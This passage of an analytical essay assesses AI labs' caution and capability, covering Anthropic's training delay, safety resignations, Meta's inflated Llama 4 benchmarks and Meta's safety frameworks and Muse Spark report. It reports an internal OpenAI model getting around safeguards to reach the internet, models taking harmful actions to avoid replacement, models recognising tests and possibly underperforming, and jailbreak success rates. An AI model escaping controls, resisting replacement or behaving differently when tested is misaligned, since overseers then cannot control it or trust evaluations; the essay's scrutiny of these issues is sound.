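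An act can be a good signal even if it does little direct good, so whether the delay hurt Anthropic is a separate question. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei couldn't have counted on a rise, but investors evidently didn't think the delay was a disaster. If they like this sort of restraint, a careless lab has a reason to imitate it.

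OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models. It did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival. OpenAI's delay is some evidence that it acts on bad news, but even a fairly careless lab might have stopped, because carrying on after such an incident would have been hard to defend.

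Another commenter asked whether Anthropic was "safety-washing" with its pause. Perhaps it had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Somebody replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. Outside evaluators might be a better check. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, and a lab with a lot to hide would risk a lot by granting that. Anthropic had also invited the testing group METR to look at its internal data, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks out of twelve and still improve its models as much as it did in twelve weeks the year before.

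Anthropic's delay seems to be modest evidence of care, and better evidence than Meta's delay. Anthropic risked some of its lead by putting off making a more capable model, and a faulty product doesn't explain the decision. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic is also among the labs that weakened earlier pledges to pause.

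Amodei's delay supports part of Zuckerberg's case, since it shows that a lab can slow down without waiting for others. Amodei could answer that six weeks is about as long as a leading lab dares to delay alone. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no company is likely to attempt by itself.

### People who quit

The best-known resignations over safety were at OpenAI. The company had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the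 team and soon set up a board committee on safety. In October it disbanded another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI.

Leike soon joined Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But his complaint about computing power was specific enough to check against OpenAI's records, and Altman did not dispute it in his reply.

Anthropic had a similar embarrassment in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when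 the two are in tension". Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared within a week of the posts, though he gave other reasons for it.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. He did so about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the decision was probably expensive. That makes it hard to believe that he was only seeking attention or taking part in a "marketing stunt", which he denied. It is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. His explanation, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", is a general argument, and outsiders would learn more if he listed the specific corners he believes were cut.

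Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His response is the most telling because he still worked there, knew the subject well, and had reason to reassure people. It is mainly evidence about skill, since it fits the view of the Future of Life Institute's graders that no lab knows how to control very advanced AI. Whether it is also evidence of carelessness depends on whether Anthropic is right to continue without a plan. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build very advanced AI first. Coxon evidently thinks this doesn't justify the risk.

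### Criticism from rivals

Researchers also criticise labs they compete with. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the failure to publish a report "reckless", while admitting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their release practices. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report the next month.

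Barak and Marks worked for xAI's rivals and had an obvious motive to criticize it, but that hardly matters for their claim that xAI hadn't published a report, which anyone could check. Their motive matters more for their conclusion that xAI was irresponsible, because Hendrycks' answer left open the possibility that xAI had done the tests and not written them up. Rivals are useful for pointing out facts that outsiders can then confirm, but their opinions of one another's characters are worth much less.

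### The people nobody hears from

Some former employees have signed agreements not to criticise the company they left. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, refused, although he believed he would lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former staff from the agreements. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest, founded and leads the AI Futures Project, the group that put Anthropic's delay at two to three days.

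A co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance deals had also included such agreements, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In her 2025 memoir *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, accuses the company's leaders of ignoring serious harm. Meta enforced her severance agreement through an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book. The company called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Later that year, current and former employees alleged to the US Congress that Meta had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this, saying that the claims relied on a few selectively leaked documents and that it had approved many studies of young people's safety.

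None of this concerned catastrophic risk from AI, and Meta disputes most of it. But if Meta's AI researchers expect the company to pursue critics, the fact that none of them has spoken out as Coxon did is weak evidence that nothing is wrong there.

Hiring can mislead in the same way. Suppose two labs behave identically and have 1,000 researchers each, but one has recruited 500 people who worry about catastrophe and the other only 50. If 2% of the worried staff at each lab resign in protest, the first lab will have ten public resignations and the second will have one. Anthropic has long attracted people who care about safety, so it should expect more of these resignations than Meta even if it is no more reckless. People who leave in protest are also the most alarmed members of any staff, so their view may not be typical.

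Those who stay have the opposite bias, partly because many own shares. Someone with 50,000 Anthropic shares gained about $730,000 on paper the day Amodei announced the delay. A shareholder's praise for the company's caution is therefore weak evidence unless it is backed by facts others can check, but criticism from the same person deserves more attention. After Coxon resigned, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, ten weeks before the company's IPO.

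## Evidence of capability: benchmarks, releases and independent tests

Outsiders can find out how capable a lab's released models are by running them, without relying on executives or staff. They can also look at the lab's own benchmark scores (a benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), user reports, and the money, staff and computing power available for its next model. All of this evidence can mislead, and some of it has misled people about Meta since 2025.

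### How the evidence misleads

The lab's own table of scores usually appears first. The lab chooses which benchmarks and rivals to include, and how much effort each model can put into an answer. These choices could make the comparison unfair even if every score is correct. For example, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at low effort and 58 at the highest setting, which cost ten times as much per task.

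Outside testers avoid much of this by setting the conditions themselves, but the models may have seen their questions before. Vals AI warns that test questions can leak into training data, either directly or through text that other models generate. A model may then score well by remembering answers. Testers respond by keeping questions or answers secret. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its index that rests on private material, to 40%, to make it harder for labs to game. In late October it raised the share to 60%. Even secret questions are not perfectly safe, because testers normally have to send them to the lab's servers to test a closed model.

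Small differences in score often mean little. One science benchmark in the index has 70 tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59%. If those tasks are a random sample of the similar tasks a scientist might set, the standard error of each score is about √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 70), or 6 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models attempted the same tasks, but a four-point gap is still weak evidence that one is better.

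Artificial Analysis uses AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade its test of office work, which makes up 15% of the index. It uses three judges to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models. Any remaining bias would work against labs such as Meta that have no judge on the panel. The testers also have business interests. Vals sells evaluation software, according to the research firm Sacra, and Artificial Analysis often gets models from labs before release. Both facts are reasons to compare results from several testers, though neither shows that anyone has altered a score.

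Users bring tasks that no lab trained for, so they can notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss. But early users may be running a faulty installation, and many are judging an app rather than the model behind it.

Money, staff and computing power help to predict a lab's future models, though a lab can waste all of them. According to Forlini, Meta plans capital spending of $145 billion for 2026, 101% more than in 2025. That implies it spent about $72 billion in 2025, the year of its most embarrassing release.

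### Llama 4

Meta released the Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. According to Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, the company claimed that the mid-sized model, Maverick, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o on many well-known benchmarks. Reddit users were scathing, and Mowshowitz observed that the models had middling or worse results on almost every independent benchmark. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 18 points and the smaller Scout 13.

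The most damaging dispute was over LMArena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which chess also uses. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their contests. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second on the site. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that it did not release. When the site added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

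Meta's announcement did use the word "experimental", so a careful reader could have spotted the difference. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the group that built Llama 4, denied a rumour that Meta had trained its models on test answers. He blamed some of the poor results on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly.

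Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He was still Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, but his lab had not built it.

Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if nobody tunes anything. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. That could move a model a few places in a close field, but probably not from 32nd to second, so the tuning for voters must explain most of the difference.

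### A new lab inside Meta

Zuckerberg began to restructure Meta's AI work in June 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels training data, largely to hire its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. He was to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which now builds the company's leading models. By Williams' account, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, and it hired several people from OpenAI. OpenAI's head of research wrote to his staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

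The division had recruited more than 50 researchers by August. In October Meta laid off 600 people from its older AI units. The new team finished pretraining its first model, code-named Avocado, by the end of December and planned to release it in March 2026. Then the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the release because Avocado did worse than the leading labs' models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing.

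### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access, and in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) the model scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing it with Llama 4 is slightly unfair, because Llama 4 models answered at once whereas Muse Spark could reason at length first, but Muse Spark was still a very large improvement for a single release.

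Muse Spark was uneven, though. It ranked second at understanding images among the models Artificial Analysis had tested. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 47 on the firm's coding index, against 57 for GPT-5.4. Its Elo rating on realistic office tasks was 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4. By the formula above, GPT-5.4 would have produced the better work about 81% of the time. In Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026), the model ranked anywhere from 3rd out of 145 on one benchmark to 97th out of 129 on another.

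Meta's own table for Muse Spark was more careful than the one for Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains that the company generally gave each rival the higher of the rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, Meta reported 58% for Muse Spark and Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%, but both scores may well be right because they are for different modes. Meta's figure was for a "contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work in parallel, while Artificial Analysis tested the ordinary "thinking" mode.

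Muse Spark was also Meta's first model without open weights, and at launch it had no public interface for developers. Outsiders had been able to run Llama 4 on their own machines and find that it was disappointing, but they couldn't test Muse Spark that way. Meta returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer, but kept its best models closed.

Three updates to Muse Spark followed in five months, then a larger model, Muse Wonder. Their scores are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis kept making its index harder or changing its contents. In July, the firm's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the April model at 43, down from 52. Its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the September model 62, but its later page *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* lists the same model at 36.

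| Model | Release | Score at launch | Later score for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | September 2026 | 62 | 36 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 56 | 50 or lower |

Meta's models improved from April to August and again in October, although their launch scores suggest a very small gain by August and a drop in October. On a single version of the index, Meta gained 11 points from April to August (43 to 54). On the current version, the standard Muse Wonder scores 44, 8 points more than Muse Spark 1.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

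### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its coding tool. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) lists both wins and losses from Meta's table. Meta's results look less flattering beside the outside results.

| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Comparison |
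|---|---|---|
| Long software projects (Meta's table) | 57.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46.3% |
| Legal work (Meta's table) | 13.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.6% |
| Rebuilding a program from scratch (Meta's table) | 59% | Claude Opus 5.5, 70.5% |
| Artificial Analysis index at launch | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Artificial Analysis index, 27 October | 50 or lower | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Vals Index, 16 November | Outside the top three | Claude Fable 5.2, 71.3% |

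Meta warns in its model card that it may not have found the best prompts and tools for its rivals' models, and that the scores for long software projects are not a controlled comparison. For two of the rivals, Meta took those scores from a public leaderboard, where the models had run inside their makers' own coding tools. The 11-point lead in the first row may therefore be partly due to differences in set-up.

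According to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026), Muse Wonder Full was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, when Astra scored 53. Fifteen days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. Astra scored 57 on it, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and a Google model came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full must therefore have scored 50 or less, at least seven points behind Astra, although neither model is known to have changed.

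One possible reason is that Meta had trained its model with the older, more public tests in mind, which helped less on the new private ones. Another is that the new version gives more weight to scientific research and difficult coding, where the model may be weaker. The individual scores don't settle the question. Muse Wonder Full leads on only one benchmark, which involves long professional documents and has public questions. But the standard Muse Wonder scored 68.1% on a private test of office automation, not far below the best model's 78%.

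Meta anticipated the accusation, which AI developers call "benchmaxxing". It plotted its models' scores on the kinds of tasks it had targeted late in training against their scores on tasks it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta says this is because skills carry over better when the underlying model is larger. That is plausible, and this is the right kind of test to run. But Meta decided which tasks counted as untargeted and compared the model only with its predecessor, so the plot can't show whether Meta's models generalise as well as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

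Besides ranking Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity in October, Vals lists Muse Wonder Full among the top three models at helping people with a legal problem when they have no lawyer, and at helping people claim food benefits. In Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks*, however, the top three models on the overall index in mid-November came from Anthropic and Google. Meta was probably close behind the leading labs in general and ahead of them at a few things. *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), published by a French trade publication the day after the launch, reached much the same view and mainly criticised the price and the lack of support for businesses.

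### How long opinion took to catch up

Few people expected this in the spring and summer of 2025. Mowshowitz wrote after Llama 4 that Meta was "clearly not on the frontier". In June, while Meta was trying to hire his staff, Altman said on a podcast that Meta's AI efforts had not worked as well as the company had hoped and that he didn't think it was great at innovation. As a rival, he had an obvious motive to criticize Meta, but its recent work supported the criticism, and it released no new language model for the rest of that year.

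After Meta released Muse Spark, some opinions of the company changed faster than others. Artificial Analysis said on the day of release that Meta was "back in the AI race". *Meta's First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn't Exactly Spark Joy*, a Gizmodo review, was less enthusiastic and described the company as "playing catch-up". Twelve days after the release, Williams suspected that the scores overstated the model's usefulness. He also predicted that Meta's "metrics-obsessed culture" might help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it was close to the leading labs.

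In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) praised Meta on 16 September "after months of mockery". The praise came more than five months after Muse Spark's release and was for the Muse assistant rather than the models. In October the entrepreneur Bill Nguyen told Forlini that Meta had "caught up way faster than I thought. Like overnight".

Five months overstates how slow people were, because the doubters had good reason in April. Muse Spark was weak at coding and long tasks, and by July the revised index put it 8 points behind GPT-5.4, which was already available when Muse Spark came out. The case for calling Meta a frontier lab became strong only in early September, when Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark 1.3 behind only Anthropic's best models. Siegler changed his tone two weeks after that ranking, and Nguyen was expressing surprise roughly six weeks after it. Both follow the industry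 closely, whereas someone who last thought about Meta's abilities when reading *AGI Ruin* could easily be years behind.

Google's standing changed even faster. By 6 October, a month after Artificial Analysis had ranked Google seventh, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed the company's new Gemini 4 Argon first on the Vals Index with 68.9%, and Meta's best model at the time fourth with 58.2%. In mid-November Google's next model was third, less than a point behind the leader. Google's capability can't have changed that much within a few weeks. Its flagship was late, and a ranking of released models leaves out what a lab hasn't yet released. Testers still disagree about how good Google's models are. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It put GPT-6.2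 Astra first, and called Google's latest model an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

### What Llama 4 revealed about honesty

Mowshowitz concluded from Llama 4 that Meta was behind the frontier and was among the labs whose claims about their models "are not to be trusted". The model's poor quality was evidence about Meta's skill, and the special version on LMArena was evidence about its honesty. The two are connected because a lab with an excellent model has much less reason to exaggerate.

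Meta's better conduct in 2026 is weaker evidence of reform than it seems. Meta invited outside testers in early, treated rivals generously in its first table and published results in which rivals beat it, but all of that is easier with a good model. The delay in March is stronger evidence, because Meta then had a model that compared badly with its rivals' and chose to keep working on it. Even then, it had a strong commercial reason to avoid another release like Llama 4.

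Whether the problem could return depends on what caused it. LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined their group. If those people were the cause, Meta has largely dealt with it. But if they were responding to pressure from above for impressive numbers, their replacements could face the same pressure, because they work for the same chief executive. Williams thinks the fixation on metrics has survived.

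None of this shows that Meta was careless about catastrophic risk. Exaggerating a model's abilities doesn't hide a danger, and might even make the model look more dangerous than it is. But in a test for dangerous abilities a lab benefits from a low score, and it could get one by testing a version that refuses more requests, or has had less training, than the one it releases. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know exactly which version the lab tested.

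## Safety frameworks and safety reports

Labs write their own safety frameworks and safety reports and choose much of what goes into them. But the documents are specific enough for outsiders to compare them with earlier versions and sometimes with what the lab did next.

### What a framework commits a company to

The testing group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one. Most of them follow roughly the same steps:

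1. The company decides which disasters to plan for. The usual ones are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.
2. It sets a threshold for each. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction.
3. It tests its models before release, and often during training, to see whether they have reached a threshold.
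4. If one has, the company protects the model's weights from thieves and adds safeguards against misuse.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds back the release or stops development.

Companies also say who makes these decisions and how they will revise the policy.

If testers don't try hard to draw out a model's abilities, the model may never appear to reach a threshold, and none of the promised safeguards will apply. METR found a commitment to draw out full capabilities in only seven of the twelve policies. Nine companies said when they would hold back a release, and eight said when they would stop development. Amazon and xAI promised to hold back dangerous releases but not to stop development. Holding back a release doesn't prevent a model from being stolen or doing damage inside the company. All twelve policies also allowed for revisions, so the companies could change any of these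 promises.

People began comparing such policies almost as soon as they existed. In autumn 2023, before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, read the answers. He thought that none was close to adequate but that some were importantly better than others, and that the government should also have asked for independent risk assessments. It was a more discriminating judgement than the one in *AGI Ruin*, since he expected every company to fall short and still found differences worth reporting. (The nonprofit SaferAI has since graded frameworks in much more detail.)

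### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's first framework (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026 and added loss of control, where people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Both versions rate a model by how much it would help bring about certain "threat scenarios", such as a small group with little skill making a chemical weapon.

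| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | The model "would uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Continued development "could substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Meta's response | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it | Release "could substantially contribute" to a scenario |
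| Meta's response | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The new responses sound much softer, but the rules behind them changed less. In 2025 Meta said that it would pause work on a critical-risk model while it checked whether anything else would prevent the disaster. If something would, Meta would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again, so work might have resumed without any new safeguard. Under the 2026 version, Meta may continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", which is a stricter condition as written. But Meta gave up a plain promise to stop. Its staff could have seen whether it kept that promise, but they would find it much harder to tell whether managers were right that risks were "within acceptable levels".

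A model also reaches the 2026 thresholds more easily. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a disaster, and Meta counted only disasters that nobody could already cause "with existing tools and resources". Taken literally, this wording would have let Meta ignore a danger once a rival's model posed it too. In 2026 Meta specified that the baseline is a world without general-purpose AI.

The cyber thresholds are harder to compare. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the 2025 thresholds seemed "very high". They involved breaking into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art defences. Now the defences need only be typical for that kind of network, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

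The least reassuring part of Meta's framework is that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, leads the division that builds the models, supervises the director of alignment and risk, and approves releases. The board oversees compliance in general terms. Meta says it is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially, but the reports, including any about Wang's own release decisions, will go to Wang and the director, among others.

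### Muse Spark with and without safeguards

Meta announced the new framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is more than 150 pages long, is dated 28 April, so for the first 20 days people were using the model without the full evidence that it was safe.

The most serious finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. These tests are hard to interpret because the same knowledge helps ordinary biologists. Meta and the consultancy Faculty therefore also wrote 44 secret tasks about the steps at which people trying to make or use these weapons usually fail. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on an expert's marking scheme. A version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training gave possibly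 enabling answers on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and logistics. Meta regards these scores as a lower bound because the model had no internet access or other tools.

Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and rated the unprotected model "high" risk. A leading open-weights model did about as well on the same tasks, with 8, 9 and 12. An attacker who couldn't use Muse Spark might therefore have managed nearly as well with a model that anyone can download, which is a reason to think the release added less danger than the rating suggests. The change of wording also mattered, because under the 2025 framework Meta might have cited the other model as a reason for a lower rating.

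Meta rated the other two risks, hacking and loss of control, "moderate or lower". In hacking tests, Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of ten attacks on whole networks. On loss of control, Meta's main argument was that the model wasn't capable enough. For example, it won medals in 16% of the machine learning competitions it was tested on, below the 60% at which Meta would have started to worry.

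To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added filters and monitoring. The first two rows below are for the finished product, and the others are for the model without the filters.

| Test | Meta | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests about biological weapons | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
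| Refused requests about chemical weapons | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gave in to an attacker who adapts over several turns | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Took a harmful action to protect its goal or avoid replacement | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

The comparison in the first two rows somewhat favors Meta. It tested its own consumer product with every safeguard on, but tested rivals' models as developers receive them. Those versions may lack protections that the rivals add to their own apps. Meta's absolute figures are still good. Its framework sets a minimum refusal rate of 80% on the biological test, or 40% when someone uses standard tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta's product refused more than 90% of the time even with those tricks. This is reassuring about Muse Spark but less so about the framework, because a much worse product would also have passed.

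The tricks were also fixed templates, which don't change when the model refuses. Meta said it planned to look into attacks that adapt. When it tried an adaptive attacker on harmful requests in general, the attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time, though the product's filters might have stopped many of those attempts. The report has no equivalent result for weapons, where it would matter most.

Even a 98% refusal rate leaves some room for a patient attacker. If each new attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from enough to make a weapon. Meta also says that it deters persistent misuse and looks for suspicious patterns over time. It sensibly keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, but this prevents outsiders from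 judging how much protection these measures add. Outsiders can at least check the refusals, because the biosecurity group SecureBio provides the biological test on request and anyone with the questions can put them to Meta's assistant.

### A model that recognises tests

All of this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, but a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark for Meta. Apollo's list of findings, *Scheming research*, reports that the model showed "the highest rate of evaluation awareness we have observed to date". According to Meta, Muse Spark often called a scenario an alignment test, named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation.

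Meta then had another AI system search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. It found them in an average of 17.6% of samples on public tests but 1.0% on Meta's private ones. Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or the private ones may have been more realistic.

In three tests, Muse Spark did significantly better when it stated a suspicion that it was being tested. In one of them, which checks whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, it correctly declined 82% of the time when it mentioned a test and 57% when it didn't. Because it mentioned a test in only 8.5% of samples, its overall score would have dropped only from 59% to 57% if it had done no better in those samples. Stated suspicion therefore can't have changed this result much, but unstated suspicion could have, and Meta acknowledges that its method would miss it.

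Meta said it released the model anyway mainly because the three affected tests had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and because Muse Spark hardly ever mentioned a test while Meta was measuring those capabilities. Meta also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming and found no credible evidence that it was.

This reasoning is better for some risks than for others. Meta concentrated its search for deliberate underperformance on chemistry and biology, where it had already rated the model "high", so a hidden ability there would probably not have changed what Meta did. It had less evidence against underperformance in cybersecurity, where the low rating depended on the model's failure to complete difficult attacks. A hidden ability there could have mattered a great deal, although nothing indicates that Muse Spark was hiding one, and it trailed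 its rivals in coding generally.

Outsiders can also find mistakes by reading closely. In the summary, Meta gives the suspicion rates as 19.8% and 2.0% instead of 17.6% and 1.0%. It also says awareness affected 3 of 20 evaluations, but by its own count the comparison included only ten. These errors don't overturn the conclusion, although "3 of 10" would have sounded more worrying.

Anthropic had much the same problem. Apollo Research says that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as explaining that preliminary tests had revealed no egregious misbehaviour, but that the model talked so much about being in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Meta did have a formal assessment from Apollo, and published its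 most embarrassing finding. Anyone who considers Meta's release careless because of this problem should say the same of Anthropic's.

The two companies were also alike on weapons. Anthropic had already been using stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that its best models would help people make weapons. Opus 4.6 refused so many questions about biology and chemistry that Meta couldn't measure its abilities for comparison. On the automation of AI research, Meta could cite its model's low test scores. Anthropic's model scored too high on most of its tests for them to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. Anthropic, the more capable lab, therefore had weaker evidence on this point, though not necessarily because it was less careful.

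Anthropic has used better methods to study test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to its report on Claude Mythos Preview, says researchers examined the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it wrote. They found signs of awareness in about 29% of test scenarios. When they suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness, the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its tendencies to deceive or seek power changed little. This is much stronger evidence than Meta's comparison, because the researchers altered the model's awareness directly rather than waiting for it to mention a test.

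Models' awareness that they are being tested will probably become a bigger problem. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing it.

### The retreat from pause pledges

Meta dropped its promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused all four of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The companies changed different things and gave different reasons.

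Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

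OpenAI said in 2023 that it would develop a model further only if safeguards kept the risk below its "critical" level. In 2025 it still required safeguards while such models were being developed, but added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that year that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

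Meta offered no such explanation. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the company's new framework "more rigorous" and did not mention that the words "stop development" had been removed. The lower thresholds do make the framework more rigorous in some respects, but a company that wanted readers to judge it fairly would have pointed out both changes.

The policies described as "weakened" changed to quite different degrees. In December 2025, METR still listed all four companies as having conditions for halting development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added exceptions to their policies, while Anthropic later dropped the central promise of its policy.

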